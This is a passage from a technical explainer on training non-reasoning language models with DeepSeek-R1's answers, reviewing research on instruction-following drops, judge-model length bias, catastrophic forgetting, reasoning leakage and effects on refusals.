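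But R1 didn't write the training responses for reasoning-off mode. NVIDIA used R1 for the reasoning-on examples, which kept their traces. For the reasoning-off examples, it took prompts from the same collection and had non-reasoning models answer them. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct answered the general prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered most of the others. According to the paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct also wrote non-reasoning solutions for the maths data. So the drop didn't result from training on a reasoning model's answers without their traces.

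LN-Nano also scored 69.9% with reasoning on. If R1's failures to follow instructions had caused the drop, the score should have been lower with reasoning on, the mode trained on R1's answers, than with reasoning off. The subject mix is a more likely cause. Maths and code made up 97% of the 33 million examples in the SFT collection, and instruction following only 0.17%, or about 56,000 examples. LN-Nano finished its SFT on a smaller blend that focused on chat, instruction following and tool use, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

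The subject mix may not fully explain the drop in instruction following, because the reasoning-on and reasoning-off modes share the same parameters. LN-Nano's first stage of SFT used only reasoning traces, which could have affected its behaviour with reasoning off. NVIDIA didn't train a version without the traces, so we can't separate their effect from that of the subject mix. After SFT, LN-Nano also scored 12.4 points below Meta's model on MATH-500 with reasoning off, despite all the maths data, so the drop in instruction following didn't come with better direct maths.

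Preference tuning restored LN-Nano's IFEval score. NVIDIA ran two rounds of a method called RPO. The first was mainly meant to improve control over the reasoning switch, and the second used the model's own responses to improve instruction following. The finished model scored 82.1% with reasoning off and 79.3% with it on.

The 49-billion-parameter LN-Super had a similar drop. With reasoning off, it scored 83.0% after SFT, compared with 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model NVIDIA had compressed to make it. This time NVIDIA used a short run of RL, in which a program rewarded the model for following the one to ten instructions in each prompt. After this and further training for chat, the finished model scored 89.0%.

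The program worked in much the same way as IFEval's checks, so part of that recovery may be specific to the kinds of instruction that IFEval tests. Scores on different instruction-following benchmarks can differ widely. The non-reasoning Olmo 3.1 model scores 88.8% on IFEval and 39.7% on IFBench. A developer who repairs instruction following after SFT needs a second benchmark, with instructions that the repair didn't cover, to measure how much has recovered.

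## Why can chat ratings fall when the answers are more accurate?

In the direct experiment, the student trained on R1's answers did slightly better at maths than the one trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers and equally well at coding, but its chat ratings were lower on both AlignBench and MT-Bench. It also did better at maths than the student trained on community answers, but its MT-Bench score was no higher. A script checks whether GSM8K answers are correct, while a judge model scores the chat benchmarks and takes other qualities into account as well as correctness.

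### How a judge model gives marks

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, role play, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge writes a short explanation before marking each response, and the final score is the average of the 160 marks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard prompt, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. A short answer can easily be accurate, but it has little room for depth or detail. For maths, the judge can also see a reference answer, and the prompt lists only correctness and helpfulness. A student model that gives terse answers should therefore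 lose more marks on writing questions than on maths questions.

GPT-4 drafted AlignBench's reference answers, people corrected them, and each counts as an 8 out of 10. The judge marks several qualities separately before giving an overall mark. Correctness and meeting the user's needs count most, but on writing and role-play questions the judge also marks "richness", which includes depth, detailed explanations and examples. A response with a serious factual error can get at most 2 overall. A response about as good as the reference answer gets 7 or 8, and it must be clearly better to get 9 or 10.

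Under these rules, a more accurate student can get a lower rating. Suppose one student answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, with full explanations that earn 9 each, and gets 2 for each of the other 30. Its average is 6.9. A second student answers 80 correctly, but so briefly that each earns only 7, and also gets 2 for each wrong answer. Its average is 6.0. (These numbers are invented.)

A judge can reward extra detail even when it is false. *AlignBench* describes a question asking when the modern Olympics began, with the reference answer "1896". One model gave the right year but added that more than thirty countries took part. According to the paper, the true number was 13. The judge couldn't check this detail against the reference, praised the extra background and gave the response a 9.

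A judge can also miss errors in an answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements, but this fell to 3 when it had a reference answer. If a judge misses errors, a student model that makes fewer of them gets less credit than it should.

Maths and logic make up 204 of AlignBench's 683 questions, but the scores in *AlignBench* show that they count for half of the overall mark. If Wang and colleagues used this weighting, a 1.4-mark rise in those two subjects would account for the 0.7 marks that the student gained when R1's answers replaced community answers. The weighting may be why the student's AlignBench score rose while its MT-Bench score stayed almost the same.

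### How much do judges reward length?

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model's score changes when it writes more or less. They asked the same models to answer AlpacaEval's instructions normally, as concisely as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or in as much detail as possible. A version of GPT-4 Turbo judged each response against a normal response from GPT-4 Turbo. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won:

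| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |

One added sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the probability that model m beats the baseline b on instruction x:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

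The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The θ terms represent the overall quality of the two models, and the last term adjusts for how hard the instruction is. In the middle term, ℓ is the length of a response, σ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge's choices depend on length. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The length-controlled score is the average prediction with the middle term set to zero, as if both responses were equally long.

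With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% when concise and 51.6% when detailed. Being concise lowered its score by 27.1 points before the correction and 8.1 after, so by this estimate length accounted for about 70% of the loss. The formula doesn't separate padding from useful explanation, so if longer answers tend to be better because they explain more, the correction also removes some credit for real quality. Overall, it still seems to remove more bias than quality, because the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and a ranking based on people's votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

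Judge models differ in how often they prefer padded answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version 21 times out of 23, while GPT-4 did so only twice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares five newer judge models and finds that most favour longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favours shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down filler but still preferred complete answers to truncated ones. The other three rewarded length regardless of content.

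Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, so obvious repetition probably did little to raise their student models' ratings. Material that looks informative can raise ratings more. A judge from the same model family favored the Olympics answer for a made-up detail, and GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred detailed responses.

Length doesn't fully explain a judge's preferences. According to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), preference tuning raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model by 8.33 points, and by 6.96 points in a length-adjusted version of the test. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.73 and 3.20 points, so most of the improvement remained after the adjustment for both models. GPT-4's judgments are also similar to people's. On MT-Bench, it agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons where neither declared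 a tie, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%.

### Style without ability in 2023

Earlier student models, by contrast, got high ratings despite poor accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends.

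The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the student also used a list 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's answers and 81% of the time afterward. ChatGPT used a list again in 83% of its own second responses to these prompts. The correlation between the lengths of the student's and ChatGPT's responses rose from −0.11 to 0.62. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

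Such a change in style takes very little data. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%.

The student scored higher in maths and coding after training on R1's answers than after training on community answers, so the 2023 result doesn't carry over directly. One reason is that many of Wang and colleagues' prompts were maths and coding tasks much like those in the tests. Gudibande and colleagues also got a real gain from narrower training. The same LLaMA model scored 27% after training on 6,000 ChatGPT examples in the style of Natural Questions. Another reason is that the newer student started from a much stronger base model, which could already solve most of GSM8K. Gudibande and colleagues think that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it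 learned in pre-training, so a model that learned more in pre-training has more to use.

### Did the student learn to be terse?

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower chat scores to how short R1's answers can be. They argue that R1 often puts its detailed explanations in the trace, which can leave the final answer too concise and without the context people like in a conversation. A student trained on such answers learns to write the same way, and the judge gives it a lower score. The 2023 experiment makes it plausible that the student copies R1's brevity, since students do pick up their teacher's typical length.

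If this explanation is right, chat scores should rise as the training responses include more of the teacher's working. They do:

| Training responses | Working included | AlignBench | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 answers | Only what R1 repeats in its answer | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Summary plus R1 answers | The same, plus a summary of the trace | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| V3 answers | Everything V3 wrote | 7.6 | 8.2 |

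Summaries closed a little under half of the gap to V3 on AlignBench and half on MT-Bench, though a difference of 0.3 could be chance on a test as small as MT-Bench. But a judge that gave longer responses higher ratings would probably produce the same order. A judge that rated only correctness might too, because the students with higher chat ratings also scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, and AlignBench has 124 questions on professional knowledge.

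Wang and colleagues didn't report the length of the training responses or the students' responses, so their explanation rests on an unmeasured difference. A word count would show whether the R1-answer student's responses were terse. If they were, a length correction like that of Dubois and colleagues would show how much of the gap was due to length.

R1's answers to everyday requests were not short by the standards of 2024, which gives some reason to doubt that they taught the student to be brief. When DeepSeek released R1, it reported that the model's final answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,218 characters. Dubois and colleagues reported an average of 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo's normal responses to the same instructions. However, the March 2025 version of V3 may have written even more than R1, and the student could also have learned brevity from R1's maths and code answers and carried it over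 into conversation.

### Did R1 have too little practice at conversation?

R1 may also be a weaker teacher of conversation because it had less conversational training. DeepSeek acknowledges in its R1 paper that the model's fine-tuning data consisted mostly of exchanges of one request and one response, and that this may limit its ability to hold longer conversations. Half of the marks on MT-Bench come from follow-up questions, so a student could easily lose marks if its teacher handles them badly.

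But a lack of multi-turn practice can't explain the gap between the R1 and V3 students on AlignBench, which was just as large even though AlignBench uses single questions. That lack would also affect the student only if the training prompts included multi-turn conversations, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they did. R1 also did well at single-turn chat in DeepSeek's own tests, where it scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the first V3 scored 70.0%. However, the control answers came from a later V3, which may have been much better than the first.

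Ettinger and colleagues found that R1 can teach chat well when the prompts are conversational. In an experiment for Olmo 3's reasoning models, they began with 100,000 examples of maths, code and science, then added prompts from real users and volunteers, along with R1's traces and answers. The student's AlpacaEval score doubled from 19.0% to 38.5%. The judge saw only the student's final answers, but the student wrote a trace before each one, so a student trained only on answers might gain less.

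The mix of prompts also affected their non-reasoning models. Adding user conversations to the base mix raised AlpacaEval from 5.8% to 19.2%, while adding maths instead gave 5.4%. A developer who collects R1's answers mainly to maths and coding prompts should therefore expect little improvement in chat, even if R1 itself converses well. As with instruction following, though, the mix can't explain the gap between Wang and colleagues' students.

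### When people prefer the lower-scoring model

A lower score for shorter responses doesn't always mean users are worse off. Ettinger and colleagues encountered this problem when they tuned Olmo 3's non-reasoning models on pairs of responses, one marked better than the other. The better response was often much longer. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT judge had chosen, it was at least 538 tokens longer. A model trained on these pairs learns to write longer responses as well as better ones.

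To prevent this, the team dropped chat and multi-turn pairs in which the two responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote much shorter responses and scored lower on maths benchmarks such as MATH and AIME, where writing out more steps helps. But in informal tests, testers almost always preferred the model with shorter, more direct responses, and the team chose it despite its lower scores. The testers worked on the model and the report includes no vote counts, so this is weaker evidence than a blind trial with ordinary users.

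The model with shorter answers was also the better starting point for RL. Its scores rose more steadily than those of the model with longer answers, and ended higher. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues suspect that this was because RL limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and a model that uses fewer tokens per step can fit more reasoning within that limit.

A student may learn a different kind of brevity from R1. Olmo's training discouraged length that added little, while R1's answers may leave out an explanation that the reader needs. Chat ratings and accuracy can also diverge for reasons other than length. During RL, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct rose from 86.6% to 93.4% on MATH, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7% to 59.8% even after correcting for length.

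## Does training on another model's answers damage what the student could already do?

The students in the direct experiment were base models, so they had few assistant skills to lose. Many developers instead start from an instruction-tuned model. For them, a lower score means that training has damaged a working product. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, got worse at maths when Zhang and colleagues trained it on R1's answers alone.

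Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill during further training, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. SFT does not protect against it. The loss function includes only the tokens of the new responses, so a parameter change that makes those tokens more likely lowers the loss even if it damages another skill. Off-model data, meaning training responses from a model other than the student, may make forgetting worse. These responses contain wording and steps that the student would rarely produce, so training on them can change its parameters more. R1's answers are off-model data for any other model.

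### When chat data lowers maths scores

In May 2026, researchers tested off-model data on students that were already instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek students on teachers' replies to prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of general questions and requests. The teachers ranged from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers then gave each student 200 questions from each of IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems. Alpaca has little to do with these tests, so the experiment measured the side effects of the training.

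The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems. The loss varied a lot between pairs of teacher and student, and was greater on the harder levels of MATH-500. Qwen students got worse at maths even when the teacher was Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both much stronger than the students. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 80% is about 4 points, so a small loss on IFEval or MMLU can't be ruled out.

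This is the reverse of the popular summary of the direct experiment, "better at maths and code, worse at instructions and chat". Two differences probably explain most of the contrast. Wang and colleagues' prompts included a lot of maths and code, while Alpaca has only a few simple maths problems, and removing them made no difference. Wang and colleagues also started with base models, whereas the students in the May experiments had already been trained extensively to work through maths problems, and further training could disturb what they had learned.

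Training on the two commercial teachers' outputs is close to answer-only training, because their raw traces are hidden and the students could have learned only from the visible replies.

### Four explanations for the lost maths

The researchers tested four explanations. One is that the student copies a weaker teacher's ability along with its text. The losses with stronger teachers count against this. They also fitted a line relating each student's loss to the gap in maths scores between teacher and student, and it predicted a substantial loss even when the two scored the same. Most of the correlation came from the Llama models, which are weak at maths and tended to do the most damage as teachers. Without them, the correlation dropped to 0.389. A weak teacher may therefore make the loss larger, but it can't be the main cause.

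Another possibility is that surprising text causes large, erratic changes to the parameters. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. For a response of n tokens with total loss L, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp(L/n)$$

so a model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The perplexity of the teacher's replies was only weakly related to the student's loss. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama had generated. These lists had a higher perplexity than its chat replies but did much less damage.

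Fine-tuning could also act like random noise in the parameters, in which case the student should get worse everywhere. To test this, the researchers gave half the training examples a "mode A" label in the prompt and a reply from the original student, and the other half a "mode B" label and a reply from the teacher. The trained student did worse at maths only in mode B, whereas random noise would have hurt it in both modes. The researchers trained these students with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they updated all the parameters instead, two Qwen students again got worse only in mode B, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama got worse in both modes. The researchers suggest that this Llama couldn't easily tell its own text from that of its teacher, a smaller Llama.

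The paper's preferred explanation is that the student picks up the teacher's style of reasoning but isn't good at using it. Qwen models, for example, normally write maths in a structured layout with formatted equations. After training on the small Llama's chat replies, they stopped doing so even on maths problems. Reinforcement learning had taught them to solve problems in their own style, but not in Llama's.

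Several results fit this account:

- A small amount of further training on chat replies that the student had written before it met the teacher usually restored most or all of its maths score. These replies had nothing to do with the maths tests.
- Starting the student's response with a passage from its original self also helped. The same opening helped Llama models less, although they are weaker at maths and might make less of a good start anyway.
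- Two Qwen3 models that can switch reasoning on and off trained on replies with reasoning off. When the researchers switched it on for the tests, the models lost less, presumably because training had never touched the style of their traces.
- Adding examples of the teacher's replies to the prompt during training, then removing them for the tests, prevented much of the loss in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen and a DeepSeek model. It worked less well for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and a small Qwen. Examples from a different model never helped.

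The quick recovery is the best evidence that the students hadn't lost the underlying ability, because a few chat replies can't teach a model olympiad maths. When a damaged Qwen student made up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap to its original score narrowed but didn't close, which also suggests that the ability remained. The recovery is weaker evidence that the damage was to style in particular, because training a model on its own earlier output pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour in every respect, and so would probably repair other kinds of shallow damage too.

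Strange wording alone can't explain the harm from style, because students trained on their own replies in the manner of a pirate lost little except on IFEval, which penalises that kind of talk directly. The harm may come from how the steps are organised, or from how many there are. Replies to chat prompts tend to be short, and a student that also wrote short replies to olympiad problems would do less computation before giving its answer. This would also explain why MMLU scores hardly changed, since the student answers those questions in a single token.

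Some theory supports the idea that style alone can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier trained only on correct answers, and shows that fitting the style preferences of a new task can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on an old one. The proof uses a model that has no hidden layers and outputs a single token, so it doesn't establish that this happens in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen.

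### Is forgetting built into SFT?

The May experiments used general chat prompts. Training on a narrow task can do far more damage, as Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each of four instruction-tuned students on one task at a time, using only responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that were correct and followed instructions. For comparison, they also trained the students with RL. In the table, "Loss elsewhere" is the average fall on tasks the student didn't train on, including maths and two safety tests. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

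| Student and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

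In five of the six cases, SFT made the students' performance fall more on other tasks than it rose on the trained task, even though all the training responses were correct.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions p and q are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

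The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is zero if the distributions p and q match, and swapping them changes the result. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers KL(teacher ‖ student), which is large when the teacher often writes responses that the student rarely would. To lower it, the student has to make those responses more likely, and it may take that probability from things it used to do well. Reinforcement learning (RL) lowers KL(student ‖ target), where the target is the original student with its correct responses made more likely. The student can do this mostly by changing how often it gives each of the responses it already writes.

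A small simulation illustrates this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the student's own distribution had two peaks, learning the new task with the SFT rule reduced its overlap with the old curve by 12%, while the RL rule left the old peak largely intact. With only one peak, forgetting was slightly greater under RL than under SFT (70% against 64%). The argument therefore depends on language models being more like the two-peaked case, which is plausible, but the simulation can't establish it.

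Training on text the student didn't write isn't the only cause of forgetting. When the same students trained on their own correct responses, collected once before training began, they still forgot much more than with RL. In the May experiments, training on the student's own replies did little harm, but those were general chat replies, not thousands of solutions to one kind of task.

#### The learning rate matters a great deal

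Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of this forgetting comes from the training settings. They searched for better settings in the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. One SFT run gained as much on MMLU as RL did, with essentially no loss elsewhere.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and tested nine categories of skills it had before the training. On a set of chemistry questions, the training settings with the highest score gained 36.8 points but lost 8.5 on the earlier skills. Slightly different settings gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. A developer who looked only at the chemistry score would have picked the first settings, losing about seven more points of general ability to gain about two more in chemistry. The better runs generally used lower learning rates and smaller batches.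 Making fewer passes over the training data isn't a substitute for these changes, because severe forgetting began early in the bad runs.

Careful training settings didn't help on every task. On US bar exam questions, the best compromise gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on earlier skills. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than 2 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. So SFT can teach some things with almost no loss of earlier skills, but teaching others involves a trade-off.

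These results make published forgetting figures hard to apply to other training runs. Chen and colleagues' default learning rate was 10⁻⁴, more than twelve times the 8 × 10⁻⁶ that Wang and colleagues used in the direct experiment, though differences in batch size and method also matter. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general skills across its fine-tuned models. In its most striking case, the share of non-food questions that a Qwen3-8B model acknowledged fell from 99.6% to 10.7% after the model was specialised in nutrition. A developer using a different training recipe could lose almost nothing.

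The results are more consistent about which kind of skill suffers. Most of the losses that Joshi and colleagues measured were on tests of instruction following, code, maths and safety, where the model writes out a response. Scores on MMLU and other tests with fixed answer options stayed fairly stable. This agrees with the May experiments on maths and MMLU, and suggests that the student mostly keeps its knowledge but gets worse at producing a good response.

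IFEval scores fit this pattern less well, since they mostly held up in the May experiments. Alpaca's varied requests may have helped the students keep their ability to follow instructions, by giving them practice that a few thousand chemistry questions in one format don't.

### Maths training and the drift of a model

Training only on maths can have large side effects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems. The first learned by SFT from Qwen3-32B's full reasoning traces, the second by SFT from the same teacher's direct solutions with reasoning turned off, and the third by RL with a reward for correct results. For both SFT versions, the team kept only responses that reached the right answer.

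None of this is answer-only training. The traces stayed in the data for one student, and the teacher of the other wrote no traces, much like DeepSeek-V3 in the direct experiment. The student was also a base model. These are some of the scores, in percentages:

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT on traces | SFT on direct solutions | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
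| OlympiadBench (maths) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved every score in the table. Both kinds of SFT raised the scores on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond and lowered the other four, including one of the two maths scores.

The largest losses are partly scoring problems. HaluEval asks a model to tell factual statements from false ones, so guessing would score about 50%. A student that scores 2.3% must usually be failing to answer in a form the script accepts. Alibaba's own finished Qwen3-14B seems to have a similar scoring problem. In Huan and colleagues' tests, it scored 90.5% on IFEval with reasoning off and 42.9% with it on, whereas Ettinger and colleagues found a gap of only one point for the 32-billion-parameter version.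 The IFEval script was probably marking the trace along with the answer. That could explain the 42.3% for the student trained on traces, but less easily the 41.4% for the student trained on direct solutions. For that student, training only on maths is a likelier cause, as it was for the smaller IFEval loss in the Olmo experiments.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain on a group of other tests by the average relative gain in maths. This index can mislead. The student trained on direct solutions gets an index of +741.5 on other reasoning tasks, almost entirely because its score on one multiple-choice planning test rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. On non-reasoning tasks its index is −250.2, compared with −41.2 for the student trained on traces. The student trained on direct solutions actually lost less on those tasks, and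 its index is worse only because its maths gain, the denominator, was smaller.

#### What the drift measurements mean

The team also measured how far training had moved each model from the original. For the SFT student trained on direct solutions, the KL divergence between the trained and original models' output probabilities was 0.372 on MATH-500 and 0.283 on IFEval. For the RL student, it was 0.084 and 0.019. The team also checked how highly the original model would have ranked each token that a trained model wrote. The average shift in rank was 10.6 places for that SFT student and 0.98 for the RL student.

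To see how training changed the model internally, the researchers recorded its activations at every layer, reduced them to two dimensions, and measured how far their centre had moved. On non-reasoning prompts, the centre moved 113.7 units in the student trained on direct solutions, 38.2 in the one trained on reasoning traces, and 36.9 in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

Huan and colleagues think these shifts explain why SFT harms general skills and RL doesn't. The output measurements fit that explanation, but the internal ones don't fit it well. On non-reasoning prompts, the student trained on traces shifted internally almost exactly as far as the RL student, yet its average score fell from 45.7% to 21.1% while the RL student's rose to 53.2%. Alibaba's finished model, with reasoning off, shifted furthest of all, at 129.8, and it follows instructions far better than the base model.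 A large internal shift therefore isn't damage in itself. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that the distance parameters moved during training didn't usefully predict which runs would forget.

The SFT runs used only one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a lower one might have done less damage to the student's existing abilities.

### Reasoning that leaks into direct answers

In one example from Huan and colleagues' paper, the prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The RL student does so and then writes the email. The student trained on traces opens with "Okay, so I need to write an email", discusses the rule against writing anything before the repeated request, and repeats itself for more than 3,000 tokens without delivering an email.

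That student had learned to write traces, so we would expect a trace, though not such a long one. Leakage is a bigger problem in a model that is supposed to answer directly. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, measured leakage in Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off. In one method they studied, the model answers maths problems with its reasoning off and learns to match the next-token probabilities of a copy with reasoning on.

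After this training, the models did much better on competition maths with reasoning off. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 19.3% to as much as 44.6%. But in many of its responses, the model had gone back to reasoning at length in the mode meant for direct answers. The reasoning section had already closed before these responses began, yet they worked through the problem in the first person, gave a result, wrote a stray end-of-reasoning marker and then presented a tidy solution.

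The stray marker appeared in up to 69.9% of responses, depending on the model's size and the teacher copy's input. Responses were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before. Ordinary SFT on a dataset of reasoning examples had a similar effect, with the marker appearing in 48% to 75% of the Qwen3 models' direct responses. When the teacher copy also had reasoning turned off, the marker appeared in at most 6.7% of responses, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score barely changed.

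Most of the improvement in direct answering therefore came from the model reasoning within its answers, which would have used more tokens and made users wait longer. Answer-only training data contains neither the trace nor the marker, so this kind of leakage should be rare as long as the developer's software separates traces from answers correctly. A jump in response length after training would be a simple warning sign.

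Training on plain answers can push a reasoning model in the other direction. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions with short explanations and answers but no reasoning traces. The models quickly became less likely to write a complete trace, even on maths and coding problems. In several cases, responses that still included a complete trace were as accurate as before. The training reduced how often the models reasoned more than how well they could reason, similar to what happened to the maths students in the May experiments. A non-reasoning student has no trace to lose, but it could similarly become less likely to write out many steps.

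### Refusals and factual errors

No one seems to have published measurements of a non-reasoning model's refusals or factual errors before and after answer-only training. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of fine-tuning.

The skills that declined in Joshi and colleagues' experiments included resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and refusal of harmful requests, even though the training data was about chemistry, tool use and law. A developer who trains an instruction-tuned model on R1's maths answers could weaken the model's refusals in the same way, even if the data contains no harmful examples.

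Training on safety data written by another model can also improve refusals while weakening other skills. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), two small reasoning models, one from the Qwen3 family and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each trained on safety data that the other had written. The DeepSeek model's score on a measure of unsafe behaviour fell by 14.3 points, but the Qwen model's reasoning score fell by 22.6. Another test in the paper came a little closer to answer-only training by removing the reasoning traces from the refusals but not from the harmless responses. In that test, the smallest Qwen3 model became slightly safer (29.6% to 27.0% on the same measure) and slightly worse at reasoning (44.0% to 42.0%), though other models responded differently.

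Most research on factual errors covers models that write traces. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested twelve models on three benchmarks and found more invented facts after large-scale RL or training on long traces. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models trained with SFT and then RL generally invented fewer facts, while models trained only on another model's traces made new and subtler errors. The findings on RL conflict, but both papers found problems after training on traces.

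Some of those errors come from the reasoning, such as repeating a flawed argument or giving a final answer that doesn't match the trace. A student that writes no trace can't make them in that form, but it may learn to state confidently what its teacher had to work out first. The older imitation experiment by Gudibande and colleagues is a reason to test for this, because the student picked up ChatGPT's style but got worse at factual questions.

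## How can the gains be kept without the losses?

The losses have several causes, including missing steps and the imitation of unfamiliar text. A remedy for one cause may not help with the others, and most remedies require extra computation or data.

### A different teacher for each subject

A developer can limit the reasoning model's answers to the subjects where they help. DeepSeek did this for the original DeepSeek-V3, using R1-derived data only for reasoning tasks. For creative writing, role play and simple questions, it used responses from DeepSeek-V2.5, its older non-reasoning model, and had people check them. DeepSeek's published tests of the R1-derived data covered only maths and coding, so they don't show how much using V2.5 for the other tasks helped.

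The direct experiment gives this approach some indirect support. Training on R1's answers produced better results than training on V3's on GSM8K, but not in coding, science or chat, so a developer could take maths answers from R1 and most others from V3. But the gains may not combine when a single student is trained on the mixture. In the Olmo experiments, instruction-following data raised GSM8K scores more than maths data did, so the best teacher for a subject may depend on the rest of the training data.

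A student with several teachers might also blend their styles. The May 2026 experiments on off-model data suggest this is avoidable, because students learned to switch styles based on a label in the prompt. A prompt's subject could work like such a label.

Using several teachers had become normal practice by 2026. NVIDIA's report on its 120-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), lists DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) as teachers for competition maths, competition code and science. A Qwen coding model supplied examples of software engineering, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered financial questions. The main drawback is the extra work of running several sources of data and filtering what they produce. Chat and writing take the most work, because no script can check the answers and DeepSeek had to use people to do it.

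### Reasoning traces first, direct answers second

Another option is to train the student on full traces and then train it to answer directly. Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3's non-reasoning models this way, by taking a version already trained on reasoning traces and giving it a second round of SFT on direct answers. To see whether training on traces first helped, they compared two development versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. HumanEvalPlus is HumanEval with more tests for each function. All scores are percentages.

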